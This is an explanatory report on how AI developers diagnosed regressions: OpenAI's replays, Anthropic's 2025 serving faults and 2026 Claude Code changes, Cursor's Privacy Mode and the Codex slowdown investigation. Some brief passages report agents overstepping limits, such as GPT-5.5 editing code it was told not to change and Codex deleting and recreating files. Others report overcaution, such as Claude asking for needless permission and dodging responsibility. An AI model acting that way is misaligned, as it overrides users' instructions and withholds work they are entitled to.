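Coding agents are harder to replay because they edit files and contact other systems. An unreleased model could do real damage on live systems, so OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues found the imitation convincing only when that model could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, a store of past tool responses and read-only connections to network services. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these resources.

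OpenAI ran these coding replays on its own employees' sessions. The results suggested that GPT-5.5 was slightly more likely to misbehave than GPT-5.4, though nearly all the misbehaviour was minor. People reviewed groups of flagged sessions and found that GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, and acted when the user had only asked a question. These descriptions are specific enough to start a diagnosis. Staff could review the sessions because they belonged to employees, but employees' work may differ a good deal from customers' work.

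Staff can also use public conversations, which anyone may read. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of three models. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimates are too imprecise to detect a small regression, but an engineer who finds a bad reply this way can read the whole conversation and run it again, as can researchers outside the company.

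### What replay cannot show

Each replay stops after one new reply. If the new model flatters someone who is considering a bad decision, the replay records the flattery but not whether the person asks for more or acts on it. The earlier replies in the conversation also come from the old model, and the new one may imitate their style. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's estimates. Even if that holds for the 20 behaviours in the study, it may not hold for one that builds up over weeks.

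Old conversations also contain few requests for things the old model could not do. If a release adds a new tool, people will use it in ways that no stored conversation includes. OpenAI found some evidence that recent traffic gives better forecasts, so a stored set becomes less useful as it ages.

Replays also cannot reliably detect very rare faults. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Grader error also distorts the counts of rare behaviours more than those of common ones.

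Replaying conversations on separate test machines will not reveal a fault in the live serving stack, however many conversations are replayed. Fixed prompts sent to the live servers can find such a fault. They may be the only one of the two methods that helps customers with zero data retention, who leave no conversations to replay but whose requests may run on the same servers as everyone else's. Both methods can still miss a fault that depends on these customers' long documents or unusual instructions, unless the developer writes similar test prompts or a customer agrees to supply an example.

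## Claude's faults of August and September 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic was checking its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small canary groups. These checks did not catch three faults in its serving stack that made some of Claude's answers worse, and one of the faults did so for a month. In its postmortem of 17 September, Anthropic listed its privacy controls among the reasons it took so long to find the faults. This appears to be the clearest public example of a developer saying that limits on reading conversations made a particular regression harder to diagnose. Nearly all public information about the faults comes from the postmortem and Anthropic's status notes, so outsiders have to take the dates and percentages on trust.

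### The timeline

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each kind of chip needs its own code, so a fault can degrade one model on one kind of chip without affecting the others. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's apps and API, or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are Anthropic's names for its large, medium and small models.

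| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing fault starts to send about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers |
| Early August | Users begin to report worse answers |
| 25 August | A misconfiguration reaches the TPU servers and starts to corrupt some answers |
| 25 or 26 August | New code for choosing tokens exposes a fault in a compiler |
| 28 August | The corruption stops on Opus 4.1 |
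| 29 August | A load-balancing change makes the routing fault worse; complaints spike; Anthropic discloses the trouble with Opus |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2 September | Anthropic undoes the misconfiguration, which ends the corruption on Sonnet 4 |
| 4 September | Anthropic deploys a routing fix and withdraws the new token code from Haiku 3.5 |
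| 9 September | Anthropic tells users about the routing and token faults |
| 12 September | Anthropic withdraws the token code from Opus 3 |
| 16 September | The routing fix has reached all of Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI |
| 17 September | Anthropic publishes the postmortem |
| 18 September | The routing fix has reached Amazon Bedrock |

The dates do not all agree. Anthropic's postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August for the new token code. In the status notes collected as *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic told users on 9 September that it had resolved the routing fault and that the fault had ended on 4 September. But the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, so someone who complained on 10 September could still have had a misrouted request.

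Anthropic had dealt with part of the problem much earlier. *Outage in Anthropic* (IsDown, 2025), an outage tracker's copy of the 29 August status note, reports that Opus 4.1 gave worse answers from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August. Anthropic attributed this to a rollout of its serving software and reversed it for that model. The postmortem does not mention this note, but the models and dates closely match those of the corruption fault.

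### Short requests on long-context servers

In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing some servers for a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. From 5 August, a few shorter Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. Anthropic has not explained why servers set up for long inputs handled short ones badly. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, and many more short requests went to the wrong servers.

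About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This is compatible with the much smaller share of requests that were misrouted. If a steady 0.8% of requests were misrouted, each independently, a user would have a 30% chance of hitting a wrong server at least once within about 44 requests. A coding agent can send that many in a few tasks, because every step is a new request.

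The routing was "sticky", so once a wrong server had answered one request, it was likely to get the follow-ups. Suppose 100 people send ten requests each and eight of the 1,000 requests reach a wrong server. If each request were routed independently, about eight people would each get one poor answer and might not notice. With sticky routing, one person could get all eight and conclude that Claude had become useless, while the other 99 saw nothing wrong. Anthropic did not publish how many bad messages each affected user received, so the 30% could include many people who encountered the fault once and some who encountered it for hours.

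Misrouting was much rarer on the cloud services. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

### Thai characters and broken code

The misconfiguration of 25 August affected only the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never have appeared. This produced the stray Thai and Chinese characters and could also cause obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic's August status note also warned of malformed responses and trouble with tool calls in Claude Code. A tool call has to follow an exact format, so a single stray token can make it fail.

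The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

### How the likeliest token could vanish

The token fault came from a repair. A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and separate code, the sampler, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Claude's sampler uses a rule called top-p. It keeps the most likely tokens, in descending order of probability, until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and ignores the rest.

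To apply this rule, the sampler has to identify the most likely tokens. Claude's models are so large that Anthropic divides each one among tens of chips or more, and sorting probabilities held on different chips is slow. Anthropic therefore used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which finds the *k* most likely tokens quickly but may make mistakes about the least likely of them. Those mistakes should not matter, because the sampler would hardly ever have chosen those tokens.

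In December 2024 engineers found that the TPU code occasionally lost the most likely token when the temperature was zero. Temperature sets how much randomness the sampler allows, and at zero the sampler should always take the most likely token. The engineers added a workaround, and by August 2025 they had traced the cause to rounding. Claude calculates token probabilities in a 16-bit format, which holds two or three significant digits. To save time, the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, was converting some steps to a 32-bit format, which holds about seven.

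As a simplified example of how this can go wrong, suppose one step calculates in 32 bits that the highest token probability is 0.5013. Another step keeps only tokens with at least that probability, but it uses the 16-bit value for the same token, which has been rounded to 0.5. Since 0.5 is less than 0.5013, the step discards the most probable token, which it should have kept.

In late August Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the rounding problem, and removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in approximate top-k, which sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most likely token for certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together).

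Losing that token can change an answer a lot. In this invented example, the model is completing "The capital of France is" with a top-p threshold of 0.99.

| Next token | Model's probability | Normal chance of selection | Chance if "Paris" vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 96% | 96.8% | 0% |
| located | 2% | 2.0% | 50% |
| a | 1.2% | 1.2% | 30% |
| Lyon | 0.8% | 0% | 20% |

Normally the first three tokens pass the threshold, so the sampler never picks "Lyon". Without "Paris", it picks "Lyon" from the remaining tokens one time in five. If it picks "located" instead, the model can still write a correct sentence about a city on the Seine.

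Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and later found user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there too, as a precaution. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which reduced speed much less than it once had.

### Anthropic's reasons for the delay

Anthropic first blamed its own evaluations, which did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that wrote "located" and then named Paris a few words later would get full marks on a benchmark that scores only the final answer. But a user who watched a coding agent make an error and take ten minutes to fix it would be less satisfied.

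The evaluations were also noisy, meaning their scores varied even when nothing had changed. Anthropic wrote that, "more fundamentally", it had relied on them too heavily. This wording suggests the company considered its evaluations a bigger problem than its privacy controls, which it had discussed just before.

The symptoms overlapped and seemed to contradict each other. Each fault affected different models and platforms at different rates, so the complaints looked like a random decline with no single cause. Staff knew that complaints were rising online but could not clearly connect them to particular changes. When negative reports spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected that day's load-balancing change, because it looked like standard maintenance.

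The token fault was also erratic, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so investigating the fault could make it disappear.

Finally, Anthropic cited its limits on engineers' access to conversations, especially conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. It did not say how many days of delay these limits caused, or which of the three faults it was referring to.

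### How much the privacy controls can explain

By Anthropic's account, staff opened an investigation only in late August, when the routing fault was already about three weeks old. They deployed fixes or rollbacks for all three faults by 4 September, though not yet for every affected model. The routing fault was therefore active mostly before the formal diagnosis began, when limits on reading user conversations could not yet have slowed that diagnosis.

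Reading conversations freely might have helped staff notice the problem earlier, but probably not by much. Only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, so an engineer would have had to read about 125 random requests to expect to find one. The engineer would then have had to recognise that the answer was slightly worse than it should have been, which is difficult because good models also make mistakes.

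Detecting the routing fault did not require reading conversations. If the system recorded the length of each request and the type of server that answered it, a simple query would have listed every short request sent to a long-context server. Anthropic presumably had such records, because it could report shares of misrouted requests as small as four in a million, but its engineers had no reason to check them.

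User complaints could have helped staff find the faulty servers without opening any conversation that its user had not shared. Suppose staff had looked up which servers produced the replies in submitted reports, and found that 10% of those replies came from long-context servers that handled under 1% of traffic. Staff would then have had clear reason to suspect those servers. Regularly sending test prompts to each group of servers could also have exposed the problem.

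Software can also count much of the corruption. Thai letters have their own range in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, so a simple program can count answers that contain them when the question does not. Some of those answers will be legitimate, such as a reply to "How do you say hello in Thai?", but a sudden increase on TPU servers alone would be hard to explain without a fault. The program could also count failed tool calls and code that does not parse.

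The dates also suggest that privacy was not the main obstacle. Corrupted answers stopped on Opus 4.1 after two and a half days but continued on Sonnet 4 for another five days, although by 29 August Anthropic had publicly attributed the Opus problem to its serving software. Anthropic has not explained why they continued longer on Sonnet 4. Checking which other models had received the same change would not have required reading anyone's conversations.

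The privacy explanation is most convincing for the token fault. A program can't count answers in which a slightly odd word has replaced the best one, because odd words have no common feature. An engineer who could read many poor answers from Haiku 3.5 might have noticed sentences that went wrong at a single word and suspected the sampler. They could also have looked for prompts that failed more often than others.

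Even here, transcripts would not have been enough. If the fault depended on batch size, it depended partly on how many other requests the server was handling at the time, which no transcript shows. Anthropic eventually sent the compiler's engineers an example in code that isolated the top-k step. A server could have checked for the fault by recording the most likely token before the shortcut and counting how often it was missing afterwards. But the fault was sensitive to neighbouring operations, so the extra check might have hidden it.

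Anthropic withdrew the new code from Haiku 3.5 on 4 September but from Opus 3 only on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the fault. If engineers had been able to search Opus 3 conversations for similar symptoms, they might have shortened that eight-day delay. They could also have avoided it by withdrawing the code from every model on 4 September without waiting for proof.

On this evidence, the privacy controls probably delayed work on the token fault by some days and work on the other two by little. Outsiders can't be sure, because they don't know what the engineers tried between late August and the fixes. If staff spent most of that time guessing at prompts that would trigger a fault, the controls caused more delay than the dates suggest. A company also has an incentive to mention privacy, since it is a more flattering explanation than weak tests, although Anthropic admitted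 to weak tests too.

### Reactions to the postmortem

Some users thought Anthropic admitted the problems far too late. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a post on a user's blog, appeared after the first status note on the routing and token faults and insisted that people had not imagined the decline. The Decoder also stressed how long the problems went unnoticed inside the company.

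In *Anthropic*, a short commentary on the postmortem, Willison (2025) welcomed its detail but thought that Claude's reputation for reliability had suffered noticeably. He also drew attention to the passage about privacy. Weeks earlier, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, he had called the Opus fault notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Doubting them is reasonable in general, but it may also help explain why a real fault could go on for weeks before anyone took the complaints seriously.

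Engineers at rival companies were fairly sympathetic. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Clive Chan of OpenAI, who praised the people who did the debugging and wrote it up. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether the flexibility of using three kinds of chip justified the harm to development speed and customers. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, apologised and said the company had already suffered capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August.

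Mike Hearn made the most useful technical criticism, on Hacker News. He was struck by the "apparent absence of unit tests", which are automatic checks that a small piece of code gives the right result. The example code that Anthropic published for the compiler problem only printed its output, so a person had to check it. The promised improvements relied mainly on more evaluations.

An engineer can unit test the sampler without user data by supplying a made-up list of probabilities and checking that the most likely token survives. Since the fault appeared only at certain batch sizes and depended on surrounding operations, one simple test might have missed it. A few hundred tests at different batch sizes, run inside the complete serving code, would have been more likely to catch it. Hearn's point therefore supports, but does not prove, the view that Anthropic could have caught the fault before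 release without reading anyone's conversations.

### What became of the promised tools

Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, which is the change most likely to catch another routing fault. It also promised to build tools to debug user feedback faster "without sacrificing user privacy", and to reuse some of the special tools it had made during the investigation.

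There is little public evidence about whether Anthropic finished the privacy-preserving tools. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's April 2026 explanation of the later faults in Claude Code, does not mention them, though it was a natural place to do so. It credits users who sent feedback from inside the product or posted specific, reproducible examples online. The omission is only weak evidence that the tools do not exist, because Anthropic could have built them for its own engineers without announcing them, and they might have helped staff process that feedback.

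The April account is more encouraging about the live evaluations. Anthropic said it had immediately confirmed that its API and the servers running the models were unaffected. In August 2025 it had taken weeks to find faults in the same part of the system. Better checks on live servers would explain the difference, but Anthropic did not say how it had ruled out a fault.

### Cursor's Privacy Mode

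Few other companies have described the same difficulty first-hand. The most explicit statement is in Cursor's *Reporting a bug*, which is general advice to users and so does not show that privacy limits delayed any particular repair. It lists what Cursor's support team can see when someone sends a request ID, a code that identifies one exchange with the agent.

| Information | Privacy Mode on | Data sharing on |
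|---|---|---|
| Which model answered | Yes | Yes |
| Whether a tool failed | Yes | Yes |
| Which tool failed | No | Yes |
| Conversation with the agent | No | Yes |
| System prompt, rules and other context | No | Yes |

Cursor acknowledges that without shared data it is difficult to understand why an agent misbehaved. Even with Privacy Mode on, it can often fix connection problems, because they do not depend on what the user or the agent wrote. Similarly, Anthropic's engineers could have traced the misrouting from server records, but odd word choices leave little trace outside the text.

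Cursor's setting applies to each request when the user sends it, so turning it off later does not reveal the original exchange. The user has to switch on data sharing, reproduce the fault and send the new request ID. A Claude Code user can instead submit the conversation in which the fault occurred. The difference matters most for intermittent faults. If a fault affects one request in a hundred at random, a user needs about 69 attempts for an even chance of seeing it again, and about 300 for a 95% chance.

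Threads on Cursor's forum show this procedure in use. In *Claude 4.5 Sonnet &lt;thinking&gt; no longer thinking?*, users complained that after an update Claude had stopped reasoning before it answered, while GPT-5 still did. An apparent staff member confirmed that several people had the problem, then asked for a request ID with Privacy Mode turned off. Cursor had detected a probable regression from public reports and wanted conversation text to diagnose it. If Cursor counted reasoning tokens, comparing the counts from before and after the update could have confirmed the symptom without any text.

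Staff also asked for requests made outside Privacy Mode when they doubted that anything had changed. In *Significant drop in code quality after recent update*, they denied any change that should significantly affect the models' performance, but invited users to send such a request as an example. In *Agent response in chat is downgraded*, they called request IDs "critical" and asked for two or three, along with a concrete prompt that the agent had failed to follow. None of these threads shows whether the lack of text delayed a repair, or for how long.

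A case from 2026 shows how limits on reading user conversations can undermine trust in a diagnosis. *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed*, by canardleteer, describes how Cursor's agent was working on a Linux project in the programming language Rust when it suddenly tried to open folders from a Mac and wrote a design document in Chinese for an unrelated website. The user, who had not enabled data sharing, feared that the agent had received another customer's session. Cursor's staff replied that the model had invented the material and that no data had leaked, and suggested turning Privacy Mode off before trying to reproduce the problem.

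The user asked how staff could know this without having seen the output. Staff may have had other evidence, such as server records showing that sessions had stayed separate, but they did not cite any. They argued that models can invent very specific names and file paths, which is true but does not show where these ones came from. The user then emailed a transcript and posted a list of the agent's tool calls, which showed that the foreign paths had appeared without a web search and did not exist on the user's computer. Staff opened a ticket for a closer look only after seeing these details, and they had not reported a cause by the user's last message in the thread.

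## Diagnosis from conversations that users submit

Users of OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can send staff the original session by typing `/feedback`, which people who use Cursor in Privacy Mode cannot do. Both companies used these reports in long investigations of their coding agents, OpenAI in October 2025 and Anthropic in March and April 2026. In both cases, users had complained for weeks about a decline that staff could not at first find in their own measurements.

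### What a user sends

*Improve feedback (#5661)*, a change to Codex's public code, shows how OpenAI's feedback command works. The user first picks a category: bug, bad result, good result or other. They can add a note and choose whether to include logs. If they agree, Codex uploads its recent activity log and a record of the session. If they refuse, OpenAI still receives the category, the note, the Codex version number and a thread ID identifying the session.

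The program then offers a link to a public bug-report form with the thread ID already filled in. The user can describe the problem there without publishing any code, and staff can use the ID to find the private upload.

A program on a laptop can report its own version but not which server or chip handled a request, so that information has to come from OpenAI's records. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team's account of its investigation, engineers could trace a reported conversation through OpenAI's systems to the exact hardware that had run the model.

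The log is limited to about the most recent 4 megabytes of entries, according to OpenAI's technical notes, *Codex Telemetry*. In a session that has run all day, the entries from when things went wrong may already be gone.

Claude Code's `/feedback` command sends Anthropic the full conversation history, including code. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes a second route. Claude Code sometimes asks users how a session is going, and their answer records only a rating. It may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the user selects "Yes", the program uploads the conversation, the transcripts of any helper agents and the raw session log. Anthropic cannot train models on these uploads and keeps them for up to six months, compared with five years for `/feedback` reports.

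Either way, the consent covers only one session. Some customers are unlikely to give it, because the `/feedback` command is off by default for people who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, and organisations with zero data retention never see the follow-up question.

### The Codex investigation

OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex, a model for its coding agent, on 15 September 2025, and over the next few weeks there were more public complaints that Codex had got worse. Tibo acknowledges that the team saw no immediate evidence of this in its own use of Codex or in its main product metrics. The team still assigned some of its best engineers to the problem full time, because it did not think it understood what users were describing.

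The team announced a plan and released the rebuilt `/feedback` command the next day. It wanted enough reports to spot an anomaly in any server cluster or type of hardware, which takes more reports than it may seem. Suppose 100 reports a day come in from 20 clusters, an average of five from each. If one cluster's reports double to ten on a single day, that is weak evidence of a problem, because at least one healthy cluster will reach ten by chance on nearly half of all days. If they stay doubled for a week, the total will be 70 instead of 35, which is almost six standard deviations above normal.

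OpenAI also moved all its employees to the setup that customers used. Engineers removed over 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of code on for some users and off for others, and started to remove 80 more. Sixty such switches allow more than a billion billion versions of a system, so two users with the same complaint may be running different versions. But if engineers remove many flags at once and the complaints stop, they can't tell which flag caused them.

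One group of engineers spent a working week proposing causes and testing them one by one, while staff sorted through more than 100 issues a day.

Without using any conversation text, OpenAI also trained models to relate hourly user retention, presumably the share of people still using Codex from one hour to the next, to facts about users' requests. These included the AI model, Codex version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription plan. If people whose requests ran on one type of chip tended to leave sooner, even after allowing for the other factors, that chip was worth investigating. People also leave because they have finished, so the pattern could not prove that the chip was at fault. OpenAI therefore ran the same tests on each type of hardware.

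| Finding | How OpenAI found it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse performance on some older hardware | Tests on each type, with some support from the retention analysis | Removed the hardware |
| Accuracy falls as a session is summarised repeatedly | A trend in user feedback, confirmed by tests | Changed the summaries; warned users about long sessions |
| Codex sometimes deletes and recreates a file when an edit fails | User reports | Planned limits on risky edits and better training |
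| Codex retries slow tasks with longer and longer time limits | A few submitted sessions | Planned improvements to future models |
| Answers switch language mid-sentence, in under 0.25% of sessions | A bug in the sampling code, later matched to user reports | Prepared a fix |

The second finding concerns compaction. When a session nearly fills the model's context window, Codex has the model summarise the conversation, clears the original and continues from the summary. After several rounds, the model was working from summaries of summaries, and details could disappear each time. A growing share of sessions used compaction, so more users ran into this problem even if the model had not changed.

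A company might want the text of a session even when it has reliable metrics. For example, users complained that tasks took much longer than expected, but OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved. In the submitted sessions, staff could see the model repeatedly retrying a slow task and giving it more time on each attempt, so users could wait longer even though the servers were faster.

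Engineers diagnosed the language switching in the opposite order, starting from the code and then turning to the reports. Codex restricts which tokens the model may choose, so that its output fits a required format. A subtle bug in this restriction led to sequences of tokens unlike those the model had seen in training. In the published example, Codex explains some code in English and finishes in Korean. Users had already picked out sessions like this one, whereas an engineer reading sessions at random would need to read at least 400, on average, to find one.

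The team also ruled out several possible causes. It reviewed over 100 changes to the software between Codex and the model, and compared the exact tokens that different versions had sent over several months. The only difference in the tokens was two extra newline characters around the description of the model's tools, which OpenAI concluded were harmless. Tests also ruled out the web search feature and two months of prompt changes.

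Tibo reports no conclusive large issue that would explain a steady decline, and attributes the complaints to both changing behaviour and smaller faults. That is plausible, but OpenAI gave a frequency only for the language bug and did not estimate how many complaints each fault explained. The listed faults could therefore account for most of what users noticed or very little of it.

### A fault that the investigation missed

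The investigation confirmed at least one real fault. Codex was deleting some of the user's environment variables before its own main code started. These variables are settings that tell programs, among other things, where to find shared code libraries. When Codex runs a script or compiles a program, it starts a separate process, called a subprocess, which normally inherits these variables.

A program that could not find its usual library might then use a slower one without reporting an error. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account of how he traced the fault, the outside programmer Fitch describes a calculation that took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.239, about 11 times as long. He puts the slowdown at 100 to 300 times for some work that should have run on a graphics chip. Most users would have noticed nothing, because the fault affected only certain arrangements of libraries.

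By Fitch's timeline, the first affected version came out on 1 October 2025. He reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. In the release notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI confirmed that the missing variables had caused slowdowns of more than ten times and thanked Fitch for his detailed investigation. In the message attached to its *fix*, OpenAI cited his issue and an earlier one, and explained that engineers had introduced the deletion as a sensible security precaution, without a known threat in mind.

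Fitch also claims that OpenAI's investigators failed to find the cause because their diagnostic tools loaded only after the deletion. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and Fitch's page partly advertises his skills to recruiters. The fault also cannot explain the first complaints, which began around mid-September, two weeks before the fault shipped.

However, it exposes a gap in OpenAI's tests. The team had compared every version of Codex from 0.40 onwards and found no drop, even though the fault arrived in version 0.43. The test tasks presumably did not depend on the missing libraries.

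OpenAI could easily have missed this fault in submitted reports too. A transcript would show a command running slowly, but not that the same command ran quickly in the user's own terminal. The user could make that comparison in a minute, but OpenAI could not. The fault may even have slowed some of the tasks that Codex kept retrying, though nobody has published evidence of that. Since March 2026, Codex's feedback command has been able to collect environment variables, which should make a fault like this easier to spot.

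### Three changes to Claude Code

The three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of March and April 2026 were all in the harness.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect | How Anthropic resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Less thorough work | Reversed the decision after user feedback |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn after a long pause | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | Found and fixed the bug |
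| Strict length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | Removed the limits after further tests |

The first change was a deliberate reduction in Claude's default effort level from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. The company explained the change in a message inside the product and later made the setting easier to see, but most users left it at medium. Staff knew from the beginning what they had changed, but they needed user feedback to learn that the extra speed wasn't worth the lost capability.

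The second was an accident. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made an edit. Anthropic's servers also keep recently processed text in a temporary cache to reduce the computation needed for follow-up requests. This copy is deleted after an hour without activity, so the servers have to process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. InfoQ relays an extreme case of a user with 900,000 tokens of context, whose first message after a break would use a large part of their usage allowance.

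Anthropic meant to reduce this cost by removing old reasoning once, when the user came back, but the program made the servers discard all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning behind its current step. It kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. The deletions also repeatedly prevented the servers from reusing cached text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits sooner.

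The third change added an instruction to the prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, staff ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Finding the drop did not require any user's transcript, though users' complaints had prompted the search.

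### Why staff could not reproduce the bug

Many employees used Claude Code every day, but their version differed slightly from the one customers used. One internal experiment changed how the servers queued messages. A separate change to how reasoning was displayed suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested public builds. The faulty code had also passed human review, automated review and several kinds of test. After the investigation started, Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

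Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build. OpenAI had done the same with Codex six months earlier, for all its staff. This is an easy way to catch faults that affect only customers. By Anthropic's account, though, it would not have been enough here, because the display change hid the bug in public builds too.

Staff also have to use the product as customers do. Anthropic called sessions that users resume after an hour a corner case. Willison counted 11 such sessions open on his computer after closing dozens more, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

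Anthropic later ran its automated review tool on the faulty code. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about the bug and did not report how many false alarms the tool raises on correct code.

### One customer's logs

Stella Laurenzo was the AMD director whose GitHub post attracted press coverage that April. Her analysis used records that Claude Code had stored on users' own machines, so it needed no permission from Anthropic. It covered 6,852 session files, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. Maio's *Codex Got Better because Claude Code Got Weird* repeats the main results.

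| Measure | Earlier period | Degraded period |
|---|---|---|
| Reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits without a prior read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

Claude had gone from studying code before changing it to changing it first. According to TechRadar, a script that detected Claude giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for needless permission found no cases in early March and then about ten a day. The post estimated that the depth of Claude's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February.

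Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) replied on 6 April. He pointed out that Claude Code had stopped displaying the model's reasoning, so stored transcripts no longer contained it. An analysis of those files could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He also named two real changes. Since 9 February the model had set the length of its own reasoning, and in early March the default effort had dropped to medium.

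The first objection is good, but it applies only to the estimate of reasoning depth. The files still recorded every tool call, so hidden reasoning could not reduce the recorded number of reads or increase the recorded number of interruptions.

Readers raised other objections in *Issue*, the Hacker News discussion of the post. One commenter suspected that the team's practice of running 50 or more agents at once had produced code too tangled for any model to maintain. Several noted that Claude had written the report about its own decline, which one compared to checking a broken calculator with itself. An outside site that tracks Claude Code's performance showed no problem at the time. The calculator comparison is a little unfair, because a script can count reads and edits correctly even if the model that wrote it has declined. The possible effect of changes in the team's work is harder to dismiss,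 because all the data came from one group of users.

Anthropic's later findings partly support the post. InfoQ concluded that the symptoms closely matched the three causes Anthropic identified, although the postmortem did not verify every claim. Those causes cannot explain the reported fall in reasoning by late February, because the earliest of the three changes came on 4 March. Either the estimate was wrong or something else had changed, perhaps the new way of deciding how long to think. The postmortem does not address this discrepancy.

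The post had a great advantage over submitted reports because it included ordinary sessions from before the decline. Another commenter in the same discussion had reviewed 118 of his own conversations since 6 March and found that 43% ended in signs of frustration. He had no figure for February to compare this with, so it cannot show a regression. Many users could not have supplied a February figure, because Claude Code deletes its local transcripts after 30 days by default.

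### Five transcripts, and what they settled

Cherny also asked a user who had complained of rushed work to submit the next bad session and post its feedback ID. He wrote that staff could then find out whether there was a fault or the session was "within variance". Another user responded with several IDs.

Some hours later, bcherny reported that he had read five transcripts. Server records showed that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the lowered default as the cause. He then compared turns within the sessions and found that Claude had done no reasoning before the answers in which it invented something, such as a version number or a list of software packages, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. He suspected that the model was giving some turns too little thought, and suggested a setting that would force a fixed amount of reasoning.

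This made good use of a small sample, because the correct turns served as a comparison for the bad ones, with the same user, project and program version. But the lead did not hold up well. The user tried the setting and soon posted IDs for new failures, although another user said it made a huge difference. The findings Anthropic published on 23 April did not include this explanation among the three causes. The explanation might have been mistaken, or it might describe a real weakness of the model that was not new.

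The deletion bug was active when Cherny read those transcripts, but he did not mention it in his reply. Perhaps none of the five sessions had been idle for an hour. A transcript helps with diagnosis only if it contains the fault and the reader notices what triggered it, in this case a gap between two messages.

Anthropic gives most of the credit to the users who shared examples, writing that they "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". It did not describe the examples or match them to particular faults. A good example would help diagnose the deletion bug, because an engineer could resume the same session after the same delay and see the reasoning disappear.

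Unlike the 2025 postmortem, this one does not list privacy limits among the causes of delay, which fits the facts reasonably well. Anthropic knew about the change in effort from the start and found through its own tests that the length limits did harm. For the deletion bug, the main obstacle it describes is that its own copies of the program behaved differently. More transcripts might have helped someone notice the pattern sooner, but so might counting the cached text that the servers failed to reuse after long pauses, which would reveal nothing about what anyone wrote.

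Rajesh Jethwa, the technology chief of a consultancy, told LeadDev that publishing the postmortem was constructive but that it came roughly seven weeks after the first fault. Those seven weeks are a poor measure of how long diagnosis took, because for over four of them the known cause of some complaints was a setting that Anthropic still thought was right.

### The limits of submitted reports

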